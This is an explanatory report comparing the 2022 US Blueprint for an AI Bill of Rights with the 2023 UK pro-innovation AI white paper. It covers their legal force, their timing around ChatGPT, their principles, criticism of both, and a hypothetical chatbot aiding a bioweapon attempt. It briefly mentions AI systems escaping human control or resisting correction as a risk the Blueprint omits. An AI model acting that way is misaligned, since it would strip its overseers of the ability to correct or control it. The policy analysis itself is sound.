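# US and UK AI policy before the turn to frontier risk: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the pro-innovation white paper

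## Which two documents are the baseline, and when were they written?

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* ("the Blueprint") on 4 October 2022, and the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* ("the white paper") on 29 March 2023. Both policy papers deal mainly with AI in everyday decisions and services such as hiring, lending and health care, and neither sets rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models.

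OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT between the two dates, and public and official attention turned to what such models might do next. The two papers are therefore a convenient baseline for measuring how fast each government changed course. The baseline is imperfect, partly because the papers differ in legal standing and partly because one of them appeared after ChatGPT.

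### What kind of paper each one is

Congress set up the Office of Science and Technology Policy in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology and coordinate science policy across federal agencies. In October 2021 the Office announced that it would develop a "bill of rights for an AI-powered world", and it spent the next year gathering views through panels, listening sessions and a formal request for information. The resulting Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights contains five principles and a technical handbook. It covers "automated systems" that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. These include any system that uses computation to make or aid decisions or otherwise interact with people.

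Despite its name, the Blueprint has no legal force. In a disclaimer on the second page, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy called it a non-binding white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy", does not direct how existing law should be interpreted and creates no rights enforceable in court. The disclaimer makes the Blueprint weaker than ordinary agency guidance because it rules out both types that the Congressional Research Service (2021) describes: interpretive rules, in which an agency explains how it reads a statute or regulation, and general statements of policy, in which it sets out its position or intentions.

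Some of the measures announced alongside the Blueprint did have a basis in law. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), a fact sheet from the same day, lists a proposed health department rule against discrimination by algorithms in clinical decisions. Once final, such a rule would bind the health programmes it covered, but its force would come from a statute, not the Blueprint. Tech Policy Press, in its *October 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2022), judged that the Blueprint was neither a specific plan of action nor an explicit commitment of federal effort, though it might become the basis of formal policy.

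In Britain "white paper" is a more definite term. UK Parliament's *White Papers* defines it as a government policy document with proposals for future legislation. White papers are often published as command papers, which ministers lay before Parliament and which The National Archives' *Types of parliamentary paper* describes as the place for major government initiatives. Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented this one as Command Paper 815. It was therefore government policy, which the Blueprint expressly was not, although ministers were still consulting on the details.

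It was also an unusual white paper because ministers did not mean to legislate at first. They would issue five principles to existing regulators on a "non-statutory" basis, so regulators would apply them without a legal duty to do so. The UK government expected to add a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, but said it could drop this plan if the principles worked without it.

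Binding instruments include statutes, which a legislature passes, and regulations, which an agency or minister makes under a power granted by statute. A valid regulation binds people and courts to the same extent as a statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. In the United States, an agency must normally publish a draft regulation and take comments on it. Cole and Garvey (2016) point out in *General Policy Statements* that guidance is exempt from this procedure, which is much of its appeal to agencies that want to act quickly.

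An executive order is a written directive from the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that such an order has the force of law only when the president acts under a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. Executive orders can be issued and undone quickly. Britain has no exact equivalent.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Legal effect | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
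| Statute | Congress or Parliament | Binds everyone it covers | The legislature; in the US also the courts |
| Regulation | An agency or minister, under a statute | Binds like the statute | The agency or minister, the legislature, the courts |
| Executive order (US) | The president | Force of law within the president's powers; mostly directs federal agencies | A later president, Congress, the courts |
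| Policy paper or guidance | Any department or office | None of its own | The body that issued it |

Both baseline documents belong in the bottom row.

### Foundation models, frontier AI and catastrophic risk

A *foundation model* is an AI model that is trained on a vast quantity of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Large language models, which produce text or other content from a short prompt, are one type. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), the policy paper that the white paper developed from, describes a hypothetical start-up that builds a customer-service product on a large language model and then wants to expand into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. The same model would support all of these uses, each with its own regulator or none. A government that regulates AI by use has to decide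 who, if anyone, examines the model itself.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models of their time. GPT-4, the successor to the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, was frontier AI in March 2023 but no longer is in December 2026. The phrase became common in policy circles only after both documents were published. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces its spread to the debates of mid-2023, when researchers proposed special rules for models whose capabilities might threaten public safety. Searching the two documents for the word "frontier" would therefore prove little, and it is more useful to look for references to the most advanced models under whatever name officials then used.

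*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as millions of deaths from a pathogen that terrorists made and released with an AI model's help. Developers were already testing for precursors of such harm in this period. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe it, including specialists in cybersecurity and biological risk, and then trained it to refuse more requests for help synthesising dangerous chemicals.

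*Existential risk* is catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. A pathogen that kills millions is a catastrophe humanity survives, while an AI system that escapes human control and causes human extinction would be an existential one. The distinction matters when reading official papers because a government can take survivable catastrophes seriously while regarding existential ones as too speculative to plan for.

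*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators like it because it can be counted. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, initially singled out models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold only a handful had passed when legislators proposed it. An "exascale" supercomputer of the sort promised in the white paper performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, so it would have to run continuously for 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach that threshold. Ritchie and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train the most capable models was growing fourfold a year, which would be a 64-fold increase in three years.

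Compute is a rough measure of capability. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final training loss (the error that training reduces) from models that had used a ten-thousandth of the compute, but said that some capabilities remained hard to predict. A threshold in operations identifies models that are likely to be powerful, but it does not show whether any of them can help design a pathogen.

### The dating problem

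HISTORY.com Editors (2025), in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, give 30 November 2022 as the date of ChatGPT's public release. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023, the day on which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted OpenAI's announcement on his blog. Counting in days from ChatGPT gives this order:

| Date | Event | Days before or after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2022 | UK policy paper on a "pro-innovation" approach | 135 before |
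| 4 October 2022 | The Blueprint | 57 before |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | 0 |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 104 after |
| 29 March 2023 | The white paper | 119 after |

The Blueprint predates ChatGPT, so nothing in it can be a reaction to ChatGPT. The underlying technology already existed, however. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020. The GPT-3.5 model from which OpenAI (2022) made ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, before both the Blueprint and the British policy paper. OpenAI may also have had GPT-4 when the Blueprint was published. At GPT-4's launch, the company reported having spent six months adjusting the model's behaviour, which implies that some version was working by mid-September 2022, about three weeks before the Blueprint.

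Officials in Washington could hardly have known about GPT-4, but they could have known about GPT-3. The UK Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport named it in a footnote 78 days before the Blueprint appeared, along with two other large language models, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA. The Blueprint's publication date therefore explains why it contains no response to the public excitement over chatbots, but the date cannot by itself explain a lack of attention to large language models.

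The white paper is harder to date because its main decisions were already in the July 2022 paper, published more than four months before ChatGPT was released. Those decisions were to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself, to work through existing regulators, and to issue common principles without legal force. The white paper's main addition was a larger coordinating role for central government, which industry and civil society had asked for in the consultation.

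The white paper's wording reflects knowledge of ChatGPT, or at least of the reaction to it. In her foreword, Donelan contrasted a chatbot that summarises an article with the same technology giving medical advice. In the introduction, the UK government wrote that large language models had developed "beyond expectations" over four years.

The lag between the white paper's design and its publication was partly due to political turnover. The department had planned to publish it in late 2022. Boris Johnson announced his resignation as prime minister that summer, his successor Liz Truss lost office after 49 days, and Rishi Sunak took over only weeks before ChatGPT's release. Ritchie and colleagues write that the turnover disrupted work on AI regulation. If the paper had come out on schedule, it might well not have mentioned ChatGPT, and it would now belong as clearly to the period before ChatGPT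 as the Blueprint does.

The British framework is best read as one that ministers chose before ChatGPT's release and decided to keep afterwards. They had 119 days between that release and the white paper's publication to reconsider. That was clearly enough time to add passages on the new models, but it is debatable whether it was enough to redesign a regulatory scheme that had already been through one consultation. The fifteen days after GPT-4's release were almost certainly too few for anything beyond small edits. Still, the white paper's treatment of advanced models cannot be explained by ignorance that they existed.

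The choice of starting date affects any claim about how quickly the UK government changed course. It set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models in November 2023, about seven months after the white paper but more than fifteen months after the July 2022 paper. Using the seven-month figure for how long the government's original thinking lasted makes it look quicker to change than it was. That figure is right for how soon the government moved beyond a policy it had just reaffirmed.

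### Three measures of "moving beyond"

A government can move beyond a policy paper in its statements, its institutions or its laws, and these may change at very different speeds.

The measure of words is the date when a minister, a president or a government paper first treated catastrophic risk from advanced AI as a matter for policy. Speeches take little effort and can be made quickly, so an early date on this measure shows little more than awareness.

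The next test is institutions and money, because a government that has created a testing body, hired specialists and given them a budget will find that hard to reverse. The purpose of the spending also matters. The white paper's foreword lists £900 million for computing facilities, but that money was meant to build up British AI, so it doesn't show whether the government was paying attention to AI's dangers. The Foundation Model Taskforce that followed is a mixed case. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the government first announced its £100 million as a way to secure national capability and wide adoption, then turned the body towards safety a few months later.

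The last measure is what became binding, including the type of instrument and who was under the duty. For instance, the duty that the white paper held in reserve would have applied to regulators, not AI developers. An executive order can bind within days of a president's decision, but the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* notes that presidents, Congress and the courts can all cancel one, so it matters whether a duty lasted as well as when it began. Voluntary promises by companies do not count, however detailed.

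Politicians' promises to legislate don't either. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. It won the election that July, and a year later Ritchie and colleagues found that the new government had not yet introduced them.

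## What did the White House Blueprint ask for, and what did it leave out?

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote the Blueprint for anyone who builds, buys or uses an automated system. It asked them to test the system before release, check it for discrimination, collect no more personal data than they need, tell people when the system affects them, and give those people a person to turn to. Read literally, much of this applies to a powerful chatbot. But the examples come mostly from places like hospitals, employers, schools and courts, and the text contains nothing specific about weapons, the training of very capable models or AI systems that escape human control.

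### A year of consultation

The idea became public in October 2021, when the magazine *Wired* published the opinion article *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (Lander and Nelson, 2021). Eric Lander was President Biden's science adviser and head of the Office, and Alondra Nelson was his deputy for science and society. They recalled that Americans adopted the original Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and argued that the country now needed another to guard against its powerful technologies.

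They were mostly concerned with errors and biases in ordinary products. They mentioned facial recognition that led to wrongful arrests, health care algorithms that understated kidney disease in African Americans and so kept them from getting transplants, and mortgage software that could infer an applicant's race from a zip code. They wrote two sentences about deliberate abuse of AI, both on autocracies that use it for oppression.

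Lander and Nelson suggested four possible rights: to know when and how AI influences a decision that affects one's civil rights, to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited, to be free from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance, and to have meaningful recourse when an algorithm does harm. They said the federal government could enforce these rights by refusing to buy products that failed to respect them, requiring its contractors to comply, or adopting new laws to fill gaps.

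The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) began its consultation with biometrics, the technologies that identify people or infer things about them from their faces, voices or movements. Its request for information drew 130 responses, and more than 300 people took part in two online listening sessions. In November 2021 it also held six public panels, each with a partner organisation. *OSTP Announces Public Events in November to Engage the American Public* (2021) sets out the programme, and the Blueprint's appendix summarises the discussions.

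| Date in November 2021 | Theme | Co-host | Some of the concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Consumer rights and protections | German Marshall Fund | Smart-city products, unclear rules for companies |
| 16 | The criminal justice system | Electronic Privacy Information Center | Predictive policing, risk scores before trial |
| 17 | Equal opportunities and civil justice | Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies | Exam monitoring, tenant screening, workplace surveillance |
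| 18 | AI and democratic values | Mozilla Foundation | Biased data, opaque decisions |
| 18 | Social welfare and development | New America | Fraud detection, digital identity checks |
| 23 | The healthcare system | Center for American Progress | Racial bias in medicine, cost of monitoring devices |

Nothing in the six summaries concerns weapons, large-scale disasters or large language models. However, the Office's list of private meetings includes DeepMind, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which were all training large language models, but not OpenAI. The appendix does not describe what they discussed.

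Other parts of the government also shaped the text. In launch remarks published by the White House, Nelson thanked more than 30 federal agencies, departments and components for working on these issues. In *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Hendrix, 2022), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had advised the Office for 15 months and helped write the Blueprint, said it took time to make everyone in the government comfortable with the text. Some people had at first asked why the drafters were being so negative about technology, he said. He compared the protections to seat belts, which let people drive faster.

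### Five principles and a two-part test

The Blueprint sets out five principles:

1. Safe and effective systems: automated systems should work, and should not endanger people or their communities.
2. Algorithmic discrimination protections: systems should not put people at an unjustified disadvantage because of race, sex, age, disability or another characteristic that the law protects.
3. Data privacy: systems should collect only the data they strictly need, and people should have a say in how others use data about them.
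4. Notice and explanation: people should know when a system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
5. Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can put mistakes right.

A technical companion takes up most of the 73 pages. For each principle, it describes the problem with real cases, lists what people should expect of a system, and points to laws or practices that already do something similar. In one discrimination case, a hiring tool that had learned from a company's mostly male workforce marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". In a case under the fifth principle, a hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. She tracked down the explanation, but the doctors were afraid to override the system,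 and she went without pain relief.

The Blueprint's principles apply to automated systems that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services.

The definition of an automated system covers systems that make decisions or interact with people, as well as software that only collects data or informs policy. It excludes "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting, data storage and cybersecurity, as long as it plays no part in decisions. In the second question, rights include free speech, voting and privacy. Opportunities include education, housing, credit and employment. Critical resources and services include health care, financial services, government benefits and safety.

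Sorelle Friedler, an assistant director at the Office, said at a public event that the drafters defined the scope by a system's impact because the technical choices inside a system change quickly with innovation (Brookings, *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, 2022). Venkatasubramanian gave Hendrix a similar reason in an interview published on 11 October 2022, saying that what people called AI that month could change by November (ChatGPT was released on 30 November).

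An impact test covers even a simple formula that decides who gets an apartment, and a model's size or power matters only if it changes what the model might do to people. The test can therefore cover systems that nobody had yet imagined, but it gives no reason to single out any system for special attention until somebody has worked out what that system can do.

### What the Office expected of a safe system

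The safety principle comes closest to the concerns of later frontier AI policy. One of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's examples is a commercial model, adopted by hundreds of American hospitals, that predicted which patients were likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers found that it performed worse than its designer had claimed, and its false alarms caused "alert fatigue".

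The Blueprint first asks developers to consult the communities that a system will affect and experts in the subject, the setting and civil rights, preferably before they introduce the system. It also asks them to record the concerns they hear and reconsider the system in light of them. In the sepsis case, developers would presumably have consulted the nurses who have to answer the alarms.

The Blueprint then asks for testing in conditions as close as possible to real use. The tests should cover the people who operate the system as well as the software, and a new deployment may need new tests, because a model that works in one hospital can fail in another. Testers should compare the results with those of the existing procedure, which often means comparing them with human performance. The system has to match that human baseline before release and stay above it afterwards, so a hospital should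 not switch on a model that spots sepsis less reliably than its doctors do.

The Blueprint also asked developers to identify and reduce risks, before release and while the system is in use. These included risks to people who never use the system and risks from deliberate misuse, and developers were to give the largest risks the most attention. The Blueprint said that nobody should develop or use a system designed to violate other people's safety. If a system does so unintentionally, nobody should use it until someone can mitigate the risk.

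Under the Blueprint, operators should monitor a system for as long as it is in use, measuring its performance and checking its predictions against what actually happened. They should also be able to go back to an earlier version that worked. Responsibility should lie with someone senior enough to order a rollback promptly. The data behind the system should be relevant, of high quality and "tailored to the task at hand", and developers should document why they used each source.

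The Blueprint's most demanding request is probably independent evaluation. It asks that researchers, journalists, auditors and ethics boards get "genuine, unfiltered access to the full system" in its deployment-ready version, which the company could not revoke without a verifiable justification. It also asks organisations to report regularly, in plain language, on their data, their test results (with error rates for each demographic group), the risks they found and the evaluators' conclusions. Outsiders found the sepsis model's faults only after it was in use at hundreds of hospitals.

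The Blueprint explicitly said that these measures could lead to a decision not to deploy a system, or to withdraw one already in use. It did not specify how bad the results would have to be, or who other than the organisation itself would decide.

### The disclaimer and the "toothless" criticism

The Blueprint's disclaimer makes clear that none of these expectations is binding, and it also exempts much of the government's own work. The principles do not limit any lawful activity by an agency, including police, national security and intelligence work. According to the disclaimer, police may need to withhold notice to protect their sources and methods, and national security and defence agencies should rely on their own safeguards, such as the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI. The Blueprint can inform those safeguards "where feasible".

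Harlan Yu, who runs the Washington technology and justice group Upturn, told the Brookings audience that he was extremely troubled by this passage because the protections were most needed in exactly those areas. He accepted that politics had required it and still thought the document was a major step forward. Alex Engler, a Brookings fellow who studies AI policy, was less forgiving on this point. In Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, he noted that no one from law enforcement had spoken at the launch, and he doubted that federal police forces would restrain their use of AI without direction from above.

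Other critics thought the whole document was too weak. Gizmodo's *Biden's 'AI Bill of Rights' Sounds Nice, But That's About It* faulted the Blueprint for lacking meaningful enforcement mechanisms. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* noted that IBM, the European Union and the Vatican had already published their own principles, and argued that voluntary limits could hardly work while some companies were racing to deploy AI.

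Responding in Lawfare to critics who called the principles "toothless", Engler wrote that the Office's work was never going to be enforceable on its own, because enforcement happens in the federal agencies. According to Axios, administration officials had described the same division of labour to reporters, with the health department handling AI in health care and the housing department looking into discrimination in house prices.

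The White House's launch-day fact sheet lists many agency actions, several of which rested on laws that carry penalties. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if a complex algorithm made the decision. The Federal Trade Commission was exploring rules on commercial surveillance, and the housing department promised guidance on software that screens tenants. Engler saw an advantage in letting each agency start with problems it understood. The European Union, by comparison, was trying to write fairly uniform rules for medical devices, lifts, hiring systems and mortgages at once.

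But the agencies' powers were uneven. Engler told Hendrix that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, can act against an employer that uses biased hiring software but not against the vendor that makes it. This gap is serious for a general-purpose model because the vendor may be the only party that can fix the fault. Agencies had also shown little interest in examining their own powers. Engler wrote in Lawfare that when the White House budget office asked them in December 2020 how their existing authority might apply to AI, many did not respond and only the health department gave a meaningful answer.

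The enforcement ideas from the 2021 article were also weaker by launch day. In place of the proposal to use federal purchasing power, the White House promised in its fact sheet to develop new policies and guidance on how agencies buy AI.

### Which agencies followed it?

A year after the Blueprint's release, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold of Virginia Commonwealth University began checking whether the executive branch had taken notice of it. For *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (2024), they searched the publicly accessible records of the 15 federal departments for mentions of the Blueprint by name and for work in line with at least one of its principles.

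Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint's impact on federal departments had been "limited to non-existent". Five departments had mentioned it: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve had done work in line with it after October 2022, but the researchers had difficulty connecting that work to the Blueprint. Much of the work continued earlier efforts. The health department had published an AI strategy in January 2021, and the Commerce Department's standards institute had started on its AI risk framework that July. The Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022 under a plan to comply with a 2020 executive order. Public concern after ChatGPT's release gave departments another reason to act.

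The finding about mentions is better supported than the conclusion about impact. Lage and colleagues acknowledged that officials who follow an advisory paper have no particular reason to credit it, and that tracing its influence would take interviews and a wider search. They also called for a more systematic review of agencies outside the departments, which matters for Engler's argument because the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission are all such agencies.

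The paper also has smaller problems. It counts twelve departments with relevant work but names only two exceptions, Interior and Transportation, so one department is unaccounted for. The work that the researchers could not connect with the Blueprint includes an Education Department report of May 2023 on AI in teaching, but the White House had promised recommendations on that subject in its announcement of the Blueprint. That promise is some evidence of a connection, although the department may well have planned the report anyway.

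The study shows that departments seldom invoked the Blueprint, but it doesn't establish how much the Blueprint changed what they did. The Blueprint relied on agencies to give it force, yet even on a generous reading, only a third of the departments explicitly mentioned it in its first year.

### A test case: a chatbot and a biological weapon

Suppose a company offers the public a general-purpose chatbot, and a user who wants to start an epidemic spends several weeks asking it for help obtaining and producing a pathogen. The chatbot can help this user more than a search engine could. The Blueprint doesn't discuss such a case, and the only chatbots it mentions are customer service programs that pass difficult questions to human staff. How would the Blueprint's tests and expectations apply here?

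The chatbot is plainly an automated system, since it interacts with people. It also seems to pass the second part of the scope test. The Blueprint lists safety among the critical resources and services, and its appendix includes "systems that impact the safety of communities", such as traffic control and electrical grid controls. The appendix also covers systems that may not yet exist. The Blueprint calls for assessing harm to communities as well as to individuals, so an epidemic would count.

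The test covers both the grid controller, which acts on the grid directly, and the chatbot, which only informs a person who then does the harm, because it requires only the potential for a meaningful impact, however indirect. A better argument for excluding the chatbot is that the drafters were probably not thinking about epidemics. Engler, in Lawfare, read the Blueprint as foremost an account of AI's harms to civil rights, with rather little on uses such as critical infrastructure. Even so, the test as written includes the chatbot.

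The safety principle can't be meant quite literally. Under it, nobody should design a system with a "reasonably foreseeable possibility" of endangering people or their communities, even through foreseeable uses that the designer never intended. That would rule out the chatbot, because misuse in biology was foreseeable enough at the time that OpenAI had specialists test GPT-4 for it. But it would also rule out almost any useful machine. Cars kill people every day, yet the Office held up car safety rules as a model. What the principle requires in practice therefore depends mostly on the detailed expectations.

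The Blueprint's call for consultation applies fairly well to biological risks. Companies could consult biosecurity specialists as the subject experts, and the Blueprint allowed them to keep consultations confidential before a launch, which suits a topic where openness can be dangerous. Consulting affected communities would help less, because an epidemic could affect anyone and few people know what producing a pathogen involves.

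The Blueprint fits general-purpose chatbots worst on testing. The Office wanted tests that mirror the conditions of deployment, but those conditions differ for every user of a general-purpose chatbot. The Blueprint also asks that a system do at least as well as people do now, while for dangerous knowledge a developer needs an upper limit on what the system can do. A chatbot that answers questions about pathogens as well as an experienced virologist would easily pass the Blueprint's comparison, but that same ability would worry a biosecurity specialist. A tester could adapt the comparison by measuring how much further a novice gets with the chatbot than with existing sources, but nothing in the text would lead a company to do this.

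The Blueprint's expectations on risk are the ones that best fit a company with a chatbot. They cover deliberate misuse and harm to people who never use the system, and they call for mitigation in proportion to the impact. If the company learned that its chatbot could give serious help with a biological weapon, the instruction not to use a system until such a risk can be mitigated would seem to apply directly.

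Monitoring would also apply if the chatbot runs on the company's own computers. The company could look for suspicious conversations and withdraw a faulty version. But the Office was mainly concerned with declining performance, and one dangerous user among millions would not show up in an average. If the company instead published the model for anyone to download, it could not monitor or recall the copies.

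The Blueprint's data expectations assume a system with a defined task. A hospital can explain why a sepsis model needs a patient's temperature. The data for a language model is harder to justify this way because the model learns from a vast range of text for no single task, although the Office did allow general justifications and overall descriptions in some cases. More importantly, the data standards aim to prevent errors rather than misuse. A virology paper can be accurate, relevant and of high quality, and those same qualities would make it useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

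Independent evaluation could be valuable because unfiltered access would let outsiders find out what the chatbot can do without its safeguards. But they would see it only once it was ready for deployment, too late to examine earlier risks such as theft of the model. A detailed public report might also teach others how to misuse the chatbot. The Office accepted that national security might prevent publication, in which case the information should go to oversight bodies and to officers responsible for privacy, civil liberties or ethics. These recipients would not normally know much about pathogens.

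After this process, the company could decide not to release the chatbot, as the Office envisaged. But it would make that decision alone, with no standard for how much help is too much.

The other principles add little, with one exception. The right to opt out, for example, would not help the victims of an epidemic, because they never chose to use the system. The exception is notice and explanation, under which the Office wanted designers to use "only fully transparent models" where the consequences are high, so that they could explain a system's full behaviour in advance. Nobody could do that for a large language model in 2022, so applying this expectation strictly would have kept the chatbot off the market. But the Office's examples were criminal justice and some public services, and it seems unlikely that anyone intended a general ban.

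### What is missing

The Blueprint's clearest omission is weapons. The word "weapons" appears only in the title of Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which two endnotes cite, and the words "catastrophic", "extinction" and "language model" appear nowhere in the 73 pages. The closest examples of misuse are much smaller in scale. Stalkers had used a device made for finding lost property to follow their victims, and people had used apps to create fake nude images of others without consent. In the stalking case, as in the chatbot one, a product with an innocent purpose helps one person harm another. The manufacturer added warnings only after release, and not every phone could receive them. The national security exemption does not explain the omission, because it covers what government agencies do, not private companies' products.

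The Blueprint also sets no capability threshold, meaning a level of ability or training compute above which a developer would face stricter expectations, because it defines its scope by impact. The Office did want safeguards in proportion to the harm, which in principle would demand the most from the most dangerous systems. But a developer has to know about the harm before it can respond in proportion, and the harms of a new general-purpose model are often hard to identify.

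In the Blueprint, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked developers to consult the public early and assess a system's effects on equity in the design phase, before release. It did not ask them to disclose large training runs, test models for dangerous abilities at intervals during training, or take precautions with models that only their own staff use.

The Blueprint also does not cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Blueprint discusses leaks only of personal data, and its exclusion for data storage might apply to a stored file of weights.

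The omission of loss of control is less obvious, because the fifth principle is about human control. The Office worried about staff who defer too readily to a machine and organisations that give people no route of appeal. It wanted a human reviewer's decision to take effect throughout the system. These concerns assume that the system makes mistakes and that the organisation can overrule it if it chooses to. The Blueprint does not discuss a system that might resist or evade correction.

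Agencies could have taken up some of these subjects under their own powers, as the Blueprint's defenders expected them to do for hiring and credit. The White House fact sheet shows no sign that any agency planned to. The actions it lists concern workers, consumers, students, patients, veterans, tenants and homeowners, along with the government's own use of AI and support for people who build it. The closest item is the National Science Foundation's investment of more than $700 million a year in AI research, some of it on safety and security.

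## What did the UK white paper propose, and how did it treat the most advanced models?

The UK white paper named existential risk from very advanced AI and risks to biosecurity, neither of which appeared in the Blueprint. It covered them in one sentence, which assigned them to a government unit that did not yet exist. The white paper proposed no new duty for the companies that build the most capable models, and it warned against giving those companies too much responsibility. Both positions follow from ministers' decision in July 2022 to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

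### The July 2022 policy paper

Nadine Dorries, then Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, wanted Britain to be the best place in the world to start an AI business, and she thought "light-touch" regulation would help. The government's statement to Parliament that day, recorded in Hansard's *AI* (2022), also stressed AI companies that can "innovate, grow, and flourish".

Britain had no law written specifically for AI. Regulators enforced older laws on subjects such as data protection, equality and financial services, but their powers were unequal. For example, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport noted that the Information Commissioner's Office can fine a company that breaks data protection law, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot fine one that breaks equality law. Businesses complained that they could not tell which rules applied to them,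 or that several regulators were regulating the same thing.

The department proposed six principles that existing regulators would interpret for their own fields. AI should be safe, technically secure, fair and suitably transparent. An identifiable person or company should always be responsible for what an AI system does, and people should be able to contest its results. The department did not expect all of these principles to become obligations. It would encourage regulators to try guidance or voluntary measures first, and expected to create new regulatory powers only where nothing else could deal with a high-impact risk.

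The white paper also said regulators should focus on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks associated with AI". It later directed them to uses of AI that result in "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk".

This wording suits catastrophic risk poorly, because a risk can be both hypothetical and high. Nobody had used a language model to start an epidemic in 2022, so that danger was hypothetical, but the potential harm was enormous. The department also wanted to concentrate on issues with "clear evidence of real risk". Waiting for evidence works well enough with a hiring tool, since the first unfair rejections do limited damage and show a regulator what to fix, but clear evidence that AI could help someone engineer a pandemic might come only after one had begun.

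But the department was addressing sector regulators and clearly wanted to keep them from burdening companies over hypothetical harms, so it would be unfair to read the sentence as a considered rejection of catastrophic risk. Near the end of the paper, the department said the framework would need some form of horizon scanning to handle "both immediate and long-term risks". It did not say who would do the scanning or which long-term risks it meant.

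The white paper treats large language models as an ordinary kind of AI product. One table lists the regulatory problems of a "transformer language model", the type behind ChatGPT, as harmful output, bias, and security and privacy concerns over training data. In the case study of the customer-service start-up, regulators would offer guidance as the business moved into regulated fields. The department did not discuss what regulators should ask of the company that made the model.

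The consultation on these ideas ran for ten weeks, closed on 26 September 2022 and drew responses from more than 130 organisations and individuals. In an annex to the white paper, the UK government reported strong support for context-based regulation by existing regulators, along with calls for more central coordination and some concern that principles without legal force would be unenforceable. Ministers wrote in March 2023 that industry had broadly welcomed their approach, but the consultation had closed 65 days before ChatGPT came out, so they were mostly reporting what people thought before they had tried a chatbot of that kind.

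### How the framework was meant to work

The white paper describes AI by two characteristics rather than giving it a fixed legal definition. *Adaptivity* means a system learns patterns from data and often becomes able to draw kinds of inference its programmers did not foresee. This makes it hard to explain why the system did something. *Autonomy* means some systems can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuous control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible.

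Researchers who worry about losing control of AI point to much the same properties. The government wrote that the combination can make a system's outputs difficult to "explain, predict, or control", but its examples were more modest. They were legal rulings and decisions about a person's health, which someone ought to be able to justify in plain terms.

The white paper proposed that regulators assess AI by its use in each context, rather than assign a risk level to a whole sector or technology. It noted that even in critical infrastructure, a system that spots superficial scratches on machinery can be fairly low risk. It also said that a chatbot sorting customer requests for an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Regulators had told the government that risk assessments should include the benefits lost by not using AI, which could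 be large in heavy industry or health care.

The six principles of 2022 became five, mainly because the government merged the two on safety and security:

| July 2022 | March 2023 | What the 2023 principle asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Safe use; technical security and functioning as designed | Safety, security and robustness | Systems work reliably throughout their life, and someone keeps identifying and managing the risks |
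| Transparency and explainability | Appropriate transparency and explainability | The relevant people can find out when a system is in use and how it reaches decisions |
| Fairness | Fairness | Systems do not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes |
| Legal persons' responsibility | Accountability and governance | Someone clearly answers for the supply and use of each system |
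| Redress or contestability | Contestability and redress | People can contest harmful outcomes where appropriate |

The safety principle matters most for advanced models. In explaining it, the UK government mentioned AI's "capacity to autonomously develop new capabilities and functions". The government wanted every regulator to assess the safety risks in its own field and suggested that regulators might require companies to test their systems regularly.

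The government illustrated the process with an invented company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants and might discriminate against groups that employers have rarely hired. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office would work with the inspectorate for employment agencies on joint guidance. This could cover what such a company should disclose, how it should check for bias and how applicants can challenge a result. The company would then follow the guidance. The regulators would keep enforcing existing laws, and the principles would create no new rights or routes to redress.

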